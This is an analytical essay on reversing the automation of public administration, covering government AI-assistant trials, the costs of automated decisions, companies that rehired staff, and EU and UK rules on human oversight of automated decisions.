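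Denmark has partly reversed the automation of its tax administration. Between 2005 and 2015 it cut the administration's staff from roughly 11,000 to fewer than 7,000, partly because it expected software to take over much of the work. In those years the tax authority paid out about 12.7 billion kroner (€1.7 billion) in dividend tax refunds that it later called fraudulent, with very few staff checking the claims. In 2015 ministers shut down the automated debt collection system after lawyers found that it had collected some debts unlawfully. Later governments hired thousands of people and split the authority into seven agencies. Denmark kept its top credit rating and led the UN e-government ranking in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Its software followed fixed rules and its tax office never closed, so new staff could still learn from colleagues who had stayed.

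## What trials of AI in public offices have measured

Trials inside single governments, unlike rankings of digital government, show how much labour AI saves in an office, at least for the assistants that public bodies bought in 2024 and 2025. Britain, Australia, Ireland and Slovakia gave AI tools to some of their public employees and either tested the results or asked the employees about them. These trials come closest to measuring the running-cost gap directly, but they are some way from doing so, because the officials used AI to write emails, summarise meetings and search for documents, and still made the decisions themselves.

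### What staff said they saved

The largest trial ran in Britain from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Twelve public bodies, including the tax authority and the Home Office, gave 20,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In a survey near the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

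The trial had no comparison group. Users reported their time savings by choosing a range of minutes from a list, and the analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top answer, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes. About 17% noticed no clear saving. Nearly two-thirds of the people with licences didn't answer the survey, and those who had found the tool useless had less reason to answer.

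From November 2024 to February 2025, the UK government tested AI coding assistants, and users estimated that they saved 56 minutes a day. Take-up was lower than planned. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that organisers made 2,500 licences available, and *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), reports that staff redeemed about half of them.

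Markson (2025) lists several weaknesses of the coding survey in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. The organisers didn't follow the same people from the first survey to the last, Christmas interrupted the trial, and people may have counted the same minutes under several tasks. Programmers used only 15% of the generated code without editing it. Although 65% said they finished tasks faster, only 39% thought their productivity would fall if they lost the tool.

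Australia ran its trial earlier, from January to June 2024, with more than 7,600 staff in about 60 agencies. Its Digital Transformation Agency also relied on surveys, without a comparison group. Of the users surveyed, 69% said Copilot made them faster and 61% said it improved their work, but only about a third used it every day. The Australian Treasury tested Copilot separately with 218 of its staff and calculated that a mid-level official would need to save only about 13 minutes a week to cover the cost of the licence. A government could therefore justify buying an assistant even if users exaggerated the benefit several times over.

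### Comparing users with non-users

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, gave Copilot to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 1,716 answered a survey, as did 2,535 colleagues without a licence who had similar grades and worked in similar parts of the department. After adjusting for other differences between the two groups, DWP (2026) estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

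That figure is fragile. The estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes until the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI, and that one question about attitudes nearly doubled it. The analysts may be right to think that enthusiasts naturally spend longer on some tasks, such as refining an email, which would hide part of the saving in a simple comparison.

It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measures. The department describes it as an average across eight tasks, but the savings on searching (26 minutes), email (25) and summarising (24) alone add up to 75. If people saved an average of 19 minutes on each of the eight tasks, they would save more than two and a half hours a day, but when the department asked users directly, only 30% said they saved more than one hour.

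The department gave licences only to head-office staff. No jobcentre staff took part, so the trial did not measure how quickly officials could decide claims.

The Department for Business and Trade examined its users' claims more closely. From October to December 2024 it had 1,000 Copilot licences, and gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked users to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. About a third returned one. The analysts counted the time as lost if the user had thrown away the result or had done the task only because Copilot was there.

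The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows that this correction changed the results a lot. The average saving on drafting a document fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, but the saving on summarising research halved from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and the saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6. Generating an image had appeared to save an hour and a half, but after the correction it added half an hour. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported Microsoft data showing that people in the pilot used Copilot about 1.14 times per working day. One use a day could save half an hour if it summarised a long meeting, but not if it tidied up an email.

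The department also observed people at work, at most six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and did it better. They took about as long as the others to write an email, but were slower at analysing data in a spreadsheet and did it worse. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. Eleven people are too few to prove anything, but a much better experiment in Ireland produced a similar pattern.

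### Two experiments in central banks

The Central Bank of Ireland ran a randomised trial with 143 staff volunteers. They first did a short task without AI to measure their ability. The researchers then randomly gave half of them a tool built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Some participants answered questions about an insurance company's report, while others analysed a large set of insurance data. The markers didn't know who had used AI.

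*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compares people working with and without AI on two tasks, one using a report and the other using data. On the report task, AI users scored 2.21 on average against 1.89 for the others, which is 17% better, and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50. On the data task, they scored 32.3 out of 40 against 36.5, which is 12% worse, and were no faster. The tool helped most when the answer was in one part of the report and least when people had to gather it from many parts. Participants who had done badly on the first task gained the most in quality. Participants timed themselves, so the times are less reliable than the scores.

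In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) randomly chose which employees of Slovakia's central bank could use AI. Most of those who had it produced better work, faster. The gains were larger on non-routine tasks than on routine ones, even though individual workers in routine jobs improved more. Using a simulation, Marsal and Perkowski estimated that the bank could produce 7.3% more by changing who did which task. A public employer that tried this would have to renegotiate many job descriptions.

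| Trial | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 12 public bodies, 2024 | 20,000 licences, 7,115 survey answers | Nobody | 26 minutes a day saved, by users' estimates |
| Britain, programmers, 2024–25 | About 1,250 licences used | Nobody | 56 minutes a day saved, by users' estimates |
| Australia, 2024 | More than 7,600 staff | Nobody | 69% said they worked faster |
| Britain, business ministry, 2024 | 1,000 licences, about 300 diaries | Users' guesses, and five people without AI | Time saved on writing, no evidence of higher productivity |
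| Britain, welfare ministry, 2024–25 | 1,716 users | 2,535 non-users, not assigned at random | 19 minutes a day saved, by staff's estimates |
| Ireland, central bank | 143 staff | Random control group | Report task 34% faster and 17% better, data task 12% worse |
| Slovakia, central bank | Central bank staff | Random control group | Better and faster work for most |

The randomised trials give the best evidence that AI helped, but they covered a single sitting on tasks the researchers chose. The surveys cover months of ordinary work, but depend on people's guesses about how long tasks would have taken without AI. None of the studies in the table measured how many cases, letters or decisions an office completed in a year.

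### Where the minutes go

A government benefits from saved time only if its staff use it to do more work or if it can employ fewer people. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a British civil servant's usual working day of 7 hours and 24 minutes. Seventeen officials who each saved that much would together save about one working day each day. The government could cut one of their posts only if the others could take over that person's work. If their jobs are too different to share, such as negotiating fishing rights and maintaining a payroll system, each official just has 26 spare minutes.

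In the welfare ministry's trial, 89% of users who saved time said they spent it on other work, and about 60% said they improved the quality of what they did or planned ahead. Some of that is surely valuable, but it doesn't shorten the wait for claimants or companies. The business ministry found no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity, but it had collected little data on the question, so productivity may still have changed. A few of its staff mentioned using the time for training or a lunchtime walk.

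For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers across the Korean economy in mid-2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by 3.8%. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the cut was 1.4%. Users also reported how much more they produced than before they had AI, and this had almost no relationship to the time they saved (a correlation of 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly took the gain as an easier day at work. Both measures were workers' own estimates, however, and errors in such estimates weaken the measured correlation, so the true link may be stronger.

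A study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoids some of this problem by using Danish employment data. It found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*. Workers surveyed by the European Central Bank reported saving 3.8% of all working hours, about the same as the Korean users, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The bank also questioned whether people use the saved time to produce more.

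Public managers may not be expecting more from employees who use AI. In March 2025, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). About 79% of those who used AI said it made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what their employers expected of them. Respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, so the sample probably overrepresents people who are comfortable with technology.

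In the EU countries in the same survey, 65% of respondents used generative AI at work, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. Most users had apparently found the tools themselves. This could complicate a reversal, because rehired staff could still paste case files into a public chatbot after a government had switched off its official systems.

### What losing the assistants would cost

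New Zealand's departments spend about NZ$7 billion a year on their workforce. If every official lost 26 minutes a day, replacing the time would cost roughly NZ$410 million, or 0.09% of GDP. If they lost 1.4% of their time, the Korean figure for all workers, it would cost about NZ$100 million, or 0.02%. Both sums are too small to worry lenders. New Zealand's planned cuts depend on much better technology than this, since removing 13.6% of the staff without losing any work would require saving about an hour a day per official.

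A government could reverse automation without any of this cost, because an official who decides a claim can still use Copilot to draft the letter. The 0.09% would apply only if voters were so angry that the government banned AI from its offices altogether.

The trials compared officials who had an AI assistant with officials who did not. That difference is probably much smaller than the running-cost gap that matters here, which is between an official who decides, using whatever tools the law allows, and a system that decides alone.

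### From assistants to agents

The tools in these trials are at least two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. In late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer. The weakness in data analysis found in London and Dublin is probably the most outdated finding, because current models can write and run programs to check their calculations.

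An assistant can only save time on the tasks it helps with. If an official spends 40% of the day writing and searching, an assistant that did both instantly would still leave the other 60% unchanged. An agent that handles a case from application to decision does not have this limit. The time the official spends then depends on how many cases the agent refers to the official and how carefully the official checks the rest.

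In a hypothetical example, an official needs 60 minutes to decide a disability claim without AI, and one claim in ten is so difficult that an official has to work through it from the beginning whatever AI system the office uses.

| Way of working | Official's time per claim |
|---|---|
| No AI | 60 minutes |
| An assistant saves 6% | about 56 minutes |
| An agent prepares the file, and an official reads it and decides (40 minutes) | 46 minutes |
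| An agent decides, and an official glances at the result (10 minutes) | 16 minutes |
| An agent decides, and officials see only the difficult claims | 6 minutes |

The fourth row still describes automated administration, since nobody can judge a disability claim in ten minutes. A real reversal would move the office from the last row to the third and add 40 minutes per claim, or 54 minutes if the government also gave up the agents that prepare the files.

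Even 40 minutes is two-thirds of the time a claim takes without AI, while the programmers in the British trial estimated that they saved about an eighth of the working day. An office in the last row needs a tenth of the staff of an office without AI. So the modest results of 2024 and 2025 are poor evidence that a reversal in 2030 would need few extra staff. The number of extra staff seems to depend mostly on how long an official needs to reach a decision that is really their own, and a government could shorten this time by having agents lay out the evidence well. Nobody seems to have tested how short it can get before officials stop noticing mistakes.

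### What full automation got wrong

Auditors have mostly examined full automation in older systems that followed fixed rules, rather than in today's AI. In 2020 Sweden's National Audit Office studied automated decisions on parental benefit, personal income tax and permits for learner drivers. It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient and helped them treat similar cases alike. But it also found that the agencies checked too few of the cases where errors were likely and didn't monitor the quality of their decisions well.

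From 2013 to 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, and for much of that time it accused people without any official looking at the case. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these decisions and found that 93% were wrong. People had faced penalties of up to four times the amount they were accused of taking, and some went bankrupt. The state paid back about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million in a settlement.

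Sweden's systems applied clear rules to reliable records, while Michigan's MiDAS treated mismatches in the records as evidence of lying. Modern AI agents can read a letter of explanation, which MiDAS could not, so they should avoid many of its mistakes. They may also make new mistakes that are harder to spot, because the reasons they give sound sensible.

The running-cost gap should include the cost of correcting errors. Suppose an official's decision costs £30 and an automated one costs £10. The £10 covers £3 for difficult claims, £2 for computing and £5 for audits and routine appeals. The gap is £20. If correcting a wrong decision costs another £100, the automated system saves nothing once it makes 20 more errors per 100 cases than officials do. Michigan's system made far more extra errors than that. A system that made two or three extra errors per 100 cases would still be much cheaper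 to run.

This calculation makes automation look better than it is, though, because it counts only the errors that somebody corrects. A wrongly refused claimant who doesn't appeal costs the office nothing, and may even save it money. An audit that counts only successful appeals would miss those people, and it would also miss wrong approvals, because people rarely appeal when they get too much. To measure the gap, auditors would have to have experienced officials redo a random sample of decisions, including decisions made by people, since officials make plenty of mistakes too.

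### When AI gets cheaper and checking does not

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling about 13-fold a year. In the example above, a 13-fold fall would cut the £2 of computing to about 15p and the cost of the automated decision to £8.15, so the running-cost gap would grow only from £20 to £21.85. Even if computing became free, the gap would be only £22, because the remaining £8 pays for people, and that cost doesn't fall when models get cheaper.

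Cheaper AI could still widen the gap in other ways, such as by taking over the checking as well. If a second model audited the first and officials were no longer involved, the gap in the example could approach the full £30. No government should do this before it knows whether two models tend to make the same mistakes, because if they do, the second would be a poor check on the first.

Falling prices also make automation worthwhile for more kinds of work. An agent that used £40 of computing to investigate a complicated tax return would be more expensive today than an official who costs £30, but if prices fell at Epoch AI's rate, it would cost about £3 within a year. So the cost gap per decision may stay much the same in benefits offices while new gaps appear in tax investigation, procurement or planning. The total cost of a reversal would then rise because there would be more work to return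 to people.

Epoch AI's figure is for the same performance at a lower price, but governments may prefer to pay the same price for better performance. Their AI bills could then stay flat or rise, which would slightly narrow the cost gap and probably widen the quality gap.

Falling AI prices also make a reversal less risky in one respect, because a state could buy the systems back for less. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a state that returned its tax office to officials and regretted it two years later could buy the same performance for less than 1% of its former computing cost. It would still have to pay engineers to reconnect the systems to its records.

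### Companies that hired people back

Companies face competition much more directly than governments do, and some have gone back to human staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered, and it began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in mid-2025 because a voice bot was supposed to reduce the number of calls, but reversed the decision within weeks. The union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones, and in August the bank apologised and offered the staff their jobs back. Ford and other companies also rehired people in 2026 after cuts related to AI.

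These cases count against the idea that competition always favours automation. Customers who can't get an answer from their bank move to another, so competition was one of the reasons to bring back staff. A state that restored officials where an automated service was bad could likewise come out ahead of rivals that kept the automation.

Cases of companies reversing AI automation are weak evidence about reversing automation that works. Companies don't announce that they are keeping a successful voice bot, so the news overrepresents failures. Klarna kept its AI assistant for most conversations, and its total workforce continued to shrink. Voters may also object to a fast and accurate benefits system because they dislike being judged by a machine. A company would give up such a system only if its customers felt the same way.

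Surveys about corporate regret need particular care. In 2025 Orgvue reported that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had dismissed staff because of AI, and that 55% of those who had thought they had made wrong decisions about the dismissals. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if companies believe they plan badly. The survey also doesn't show how many leaders regret redundancies unrelated to AI, and the share might be just as high.

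The two cases also differ in speed. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within about a month, when the 45 people still knew the job and most were presumably still looking for work. The bank could see its call queue every day. A government that automated its benefits decisions would need to count wrong decisions just as regularly to notice a failure that early. If it didn't reconsider until an election forced it to, many of the people it wanted back could have retired.

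## Whether a large market can afford human-oversight rules that others lack

Companies that hired people back after automating did so partly because unhappy customers could leave, whereas the European Union requires human involvement in some automated decisions by law, including decisions by governments. Few companies can ignore a market of about 450 million people, so EU members should be the democracies best able to keep such rules while their rivals do without them. Yet in 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed delaying one of the rules and loosening another, citing competitiveness as a reason.

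### How EU rules spread abroad

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules through companies. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules there, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Bradford, who developed the argument in a 2020 book, sets five conditions for this:

- The market is so large that companies lose more by leaving it than by complying.
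- The regulator has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- The rules are stricter than other countries' rules, so a company that follows them usually satisfies the others too.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily leave. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can move.
- Companies would spend more on separate versions for different markets than they would lose by selling the strict version everywhere.

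Microsoft and Facebook responded in opposite ways when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Microsoft extended the law's central rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which kept them outside the law's coverage. Software companies can often tell where a customer is and vary the product cheaply, so the last condition holds less strongly for them than for carmakers.

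### The conditions applied to public offices

Rules about a state's own procedures seem less likely to spread to other countries than rules about traded products, because a government doesn't sell its benefits decisions abroad. If Germany required an official to decide every disability claim, no company would have a reason to carry that practice to Brazil, and the Brazilian government could go on automating.

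| Bradford's condition | Rules for products sold in the EU | A rule that officials must decide cases |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Companies would lose 450 million customers | Foreign governments lose nothing by ignoring the rule |
| Regulatory capacity | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR | Each member state chooses whether to fine its own public bodies |
| Strict rules | Usually stricter than American rules | Strict in principle, with wide exceptions |
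| Targets that can't leave | Consumers stay | Claimants stay, while transit cargo and some investment can leave |
| Costly to vary by market | Often, though less so for software | Every state already runs its own offices differently |

So the EU can't count on the Brussels effect to make its rivals pay for human officials too. Rival governments would stay automated, and the EU would still bear any competitive disadvantage.

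Governments may still copy EU law by choice, but two that did so left out expensive protections against automated decisions. Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a person review an automated decision. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement that the reviewer be human, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. South Korea gave people a right to refuse some fully automated decisions from 2024, but it exempted those that public agencies make under its general law on administration.

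### Where market size still helps

A large market can make human administration easier to sustain even if no other country adopts it. Companies will put up with slow permits to keep selling to the EU's 450 million people. But market size does more to keep companies selling there than to keep them producing there, because a carmaker can build in Morocco and sell in France. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission found that 40 of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States, though most presumably still wanted European customers.

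Sellers can also delay products in markets with strict rules. Apple launched its AI features on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU about five months later, and it blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for digital companies. A similar delay could matter a great deal for cyber defence, though it would matter little for welfare software.

The EU's other advantage is its purchasing power. Its public authorities spend about 14% of GDP, or more than €2 trillion a year, on goods, services and construction, and AI companies would want some of that money. American experience suggests that a big public buyer can change a product for other customers too. Since 2001, US federal agencies have had to buy technology that disabled people can use, with some exceptions, and companies such as Microsoft built the necessary features into products they sell worldwide.

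Human review would probably spread in the same way, but only as a software feature. Suppose an AI company spends €5 million on screens that lay out the evidence in a case and let an official change the result. If 100 agencies buy the system, each pays €50,000. An agency with 200,000 disability claims a year, each taking an official 40 minutes, would need about 83 full-time officials, who would cost about €5 million a year at €60,000 each. A foreign agency could buy the same system and switch the review screens off. The company therefore loses almost nothing by selling the European version everywhere, which fits Bradford's last condition, but the larger cost, the officials' time, stays in Europe.

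### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

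Governments mostly use the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions that a law authorises. The article requires "suitable measures" to protect people in those cases but doesn't list human intervention among them, although the GDPR's preamble mentions it. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017 where a law permits them and officials have no discretion. Swedish agencies automated parental benefit and income tax with the GDPR in force. A member state that wants to automate a benefits office can pass a law allowing it, much as New Zealand did in May 2026.

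The Court of Justice of the EU closed one loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. Under that reading, she could have had no explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score worked. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

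By the same reasoning, a ministry could not avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the system recommends. The judgment does not settle how much an official must do before the decision counts as human. A court could look at how often officials depart from the recommendation, but a low rate might only mean that the system is usually right.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. The Commission presents it as the world's first legal framework for AI and claims that it positions Europe "to play a leading role globally" (European Commission's *AI Act*). Article 14 requires the makers of systems that the Act treats as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for a tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, override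 or ignore that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this requires a person to decide each case. An agency could let the system settle 1,000 claims a day while one trained official watches the overall results and can halt it. The one strict rule on individual decisions covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

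Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In the public sector they include systems that

- assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them;
- help police judge evidence or the risk that someone will commit a crime;
- help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits;
- help judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case;
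- decide who gets into schools and universities, or rank emergency calls.

The EU AI Act's human-oversight rules mostly cover functions where foreign rivals can't punish a state for keeping humans involved. The Act exempts military systems, and Annex III doesn't list business permits. The preamble also keeps the ordinary administrative work of tax and customs authorities out of the law-enforcement category, and software used only for cyber security out of the critical-infrastructure category. The drafters were looking for decisions that can harm individuals' rights, so it is probably a coincidence that the rules apply about where a test of exposure to foreign competition would have put them. Even so, their survival shows little about whether a state could keep human decisions in customs or cyber defence without falling behind its rivals.

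The rules are also cheap. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €60,000 a year per official, that pays for between one and two months of one person's time, whereas the hypothetical agency with 200,000 disability claims needed 83 people. If the Commission's estimate is anywhere near right, Article 14 requires far less than a reversal would, so the EU's ability to afford Article 14 shows very little about whether it could afford a reversal.

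### Draghi and the Digital Omnibus

Draghi's September 2024 report gave the competitiveness argument most of its force. The gap between American and European output, at constant prices, had grown from about 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Draghi blamed most of the gap on weak productivity, and argued that heavy and inconsistent regulation was one of the things holding back European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's next high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

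On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act is the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on it on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)), six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the new dates.

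| High-risk systems | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| New systems for uses in Annex III, such as benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems from before those dates | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The delay gives public offices more time, even though the bottom row looks unchanged. A ministry that starts using a benefits system in November 2027 now has until August 2030 to comply, because the system predates the new starting date. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first day. The supplier may keep selling the same model under the old terms as long as it doesn't change the design significantly.

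The lawmakers' stated reasons mostly concern preparation. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The lawmakers cite competitiveness as a reason for a narrower measure, writing common standards for companies that have to follow several laws at once. They do not argue for less human oversight in their stated reasons. However, they weakened a related duty. Organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, and must only take measures to support their learning.

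The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, records that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards only in October 2026.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The Commission also proposed to replace Article 22's right not to face fully automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The new text would also have let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it just as well. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

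Member states resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure. The Council's presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, confirmed in an April 2026 note to delegations that its new draft kept the prohibition (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026)). The point about contracts remained as a clarification in the preamble.

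Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU governments agreed their position on the wider data package on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and the two sides will then negotiate. Little of this would affect public offices, because the GDPR has always included an exception that lets governments automate by passing a law, and the Commission proposed to keep it.

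### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, then loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, in force since February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, provided it tells the person, lets them comment and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what that phrase covers.

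The main change for a British ministry is that it no longer needs a specific law before it automates a decision. Claimants can still ask for a person to review the decision afterwards, which is a weaker requirement than having a person make it. Because most people don't appeal, reviews cost much less than having officials decide every case.

A Conservative government proposed nearly the same change in 2022, and a Labour government passed it. Both argued that it would improve growth and efficiency. Labour's ministers estimated that the whole Act would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, or about 0.03% of GDP a year. The estimate includes unrelated measures, such as a digital map of underground pipes and cables, so automated decisions can account for only part of it. With so small a gain, it is hard to argue that foreign competition forced the change.

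EU market power did limit how far Britain could loosen its rules. British companies rely on a Commission decision that lets personal data flow freely from the EU, and the Commission can withdraw it if British protection falls too far. In December 2025 the Commission renewed the decision for six years, when Britain's looser rule was already law. New Zealand has had the same status since 2012, although its privacy law has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU uses access to its data to get other countries to adopt much of its privacy law, but it doesn't insist on the rule about human decisions.

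### Did competition force the changes?

The EU postponed the high-risk rules before they took effect, so no company could have left because of Article 14's actual costs. Companies may have held back investment in anticipation, as investors sold francs in 1981 before the new French government had acted. But *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reported that the Commission proposed the omnibus without a full impact assessment. Voters therefore have no official estimate of how much investment or growth human oversight would have cost.

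Draghi's figures don't show how much human-oversight rules cost. More than half of the period in which Europe fell behind came before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and all of it came before the AI Act. Draghi cited an estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones, which is a serious burden. But that estimate covers storing and processing data in general, and a company could be free of most of those costs while a person still decided benefit claims.

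A rival state also applied direct pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. A government that put officials back in its welfare offices would give the United States much less reason to object, unless an American company lost a large contract.

If competition had left Europe no choice, the omnibus would probably have gone further. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and concluded that Brussels had only bought itself time. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the loosening too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. Member states compete for investment with one another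 as well as with America and China, yet they chose to defend the structure of Article 22 when the Commission offered to change it.

Politicians nonetheless used competitiveness as an argument, as French ministers had in the 1980s. After the October agreement, the Irish minister Thomas Byrne promised that the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that competitiveness requires good regulation, because people invest where rules are clear and predictable. By that reasoning, a government that postponed a major law six days before its deadline may have deterred some investors, including companies that had already paid to comply.

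The delay most likely happened because the standards weren't ready and the mood created by Draghi's report made a long postponement easier to defend. Competition seems to have mattered more for the proposals on data and AI training, where European companies lag behind. There is much less evidence of it in the rules about who decides a benefit claim.

### What a small state can do

New Zealand has about one eighty-fifth of the EU's population. Foreign AI companies would lose little revenue without it as a customer, so it can't expect them to design a product around its rules. If New Zealand ordered the €5 million review system from the earlier example for two agencies, each would pay €2.5 million.

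If European rules lead suppliers to include review screens, records of each decision and a way to stop the system, New Zealand could buy those features for little more than the ordinary price. A government planning a reversal could write the EU's requirements into its own contracts without needing market power, and pay only for the officials. The savings would be small compared with the officials' wages, but they would cover the features a small state would find hardest to develop alone.

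A state that relies on features built for another jurisdiction's law also depends on that law's timetable. The omnibus gave suppliers 16 more months before they must build effective oversight into new benefits systems, so a New Zealand government that wants systems with such oversight in 2027 may find fewer on sale. If the EU later weakened Article 14, companies might stop maintaining the features. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would partly reduce this dependence, since a small state's own engineers could build review tools around one. Small countries can also share this kind of work, as Finland and Estonia have since 2017 through a joint institute that maintains the software linking their government databases.

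A company that dislikes slow permits gives up very little by leaving a country of five million people, but it would lose a large part of its sales by leaving the EU. A small state therefore has more reason to reverse automation first in welfare and most courts, and to keep customs and investment permits fast.

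## Whether states could agree to keep humans deciding

A small state could also keep people in charge of customs and investment permits if the neighbours it competes with did the same. EU law already works partly this way among 27 states. A wider agreement would be harder to keep, because a country might gain by breaking it and the others might not notice.

### When an agreement would help

Suppose two countries, A and B, have automated the same office, and each can either return the work to officials or leave it automated. Let *v* be the yearly value a country puts on having people in charge, *c* the difference in running costs between the two options, and *r* what a country loses to its rival if it alone goes back to officials. Assume for now that the automated rival gains exactly what the other country loses.

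If both stay automated, each scores 0. If both go back, each scores *v* − *c*. If only one goes back, it scores *v* − *c* − *r* and its rival scores *r*. The model leaves out the transition cost. With invented values of *v* = 3, *c* = 1 and *r* = 4, the scores are:

| | B returns to officials | B stays automated |
|---|---|---|
| A returns to officials | A 2, B 2 | A −2, B 4 |
| A stays automated | A 4, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

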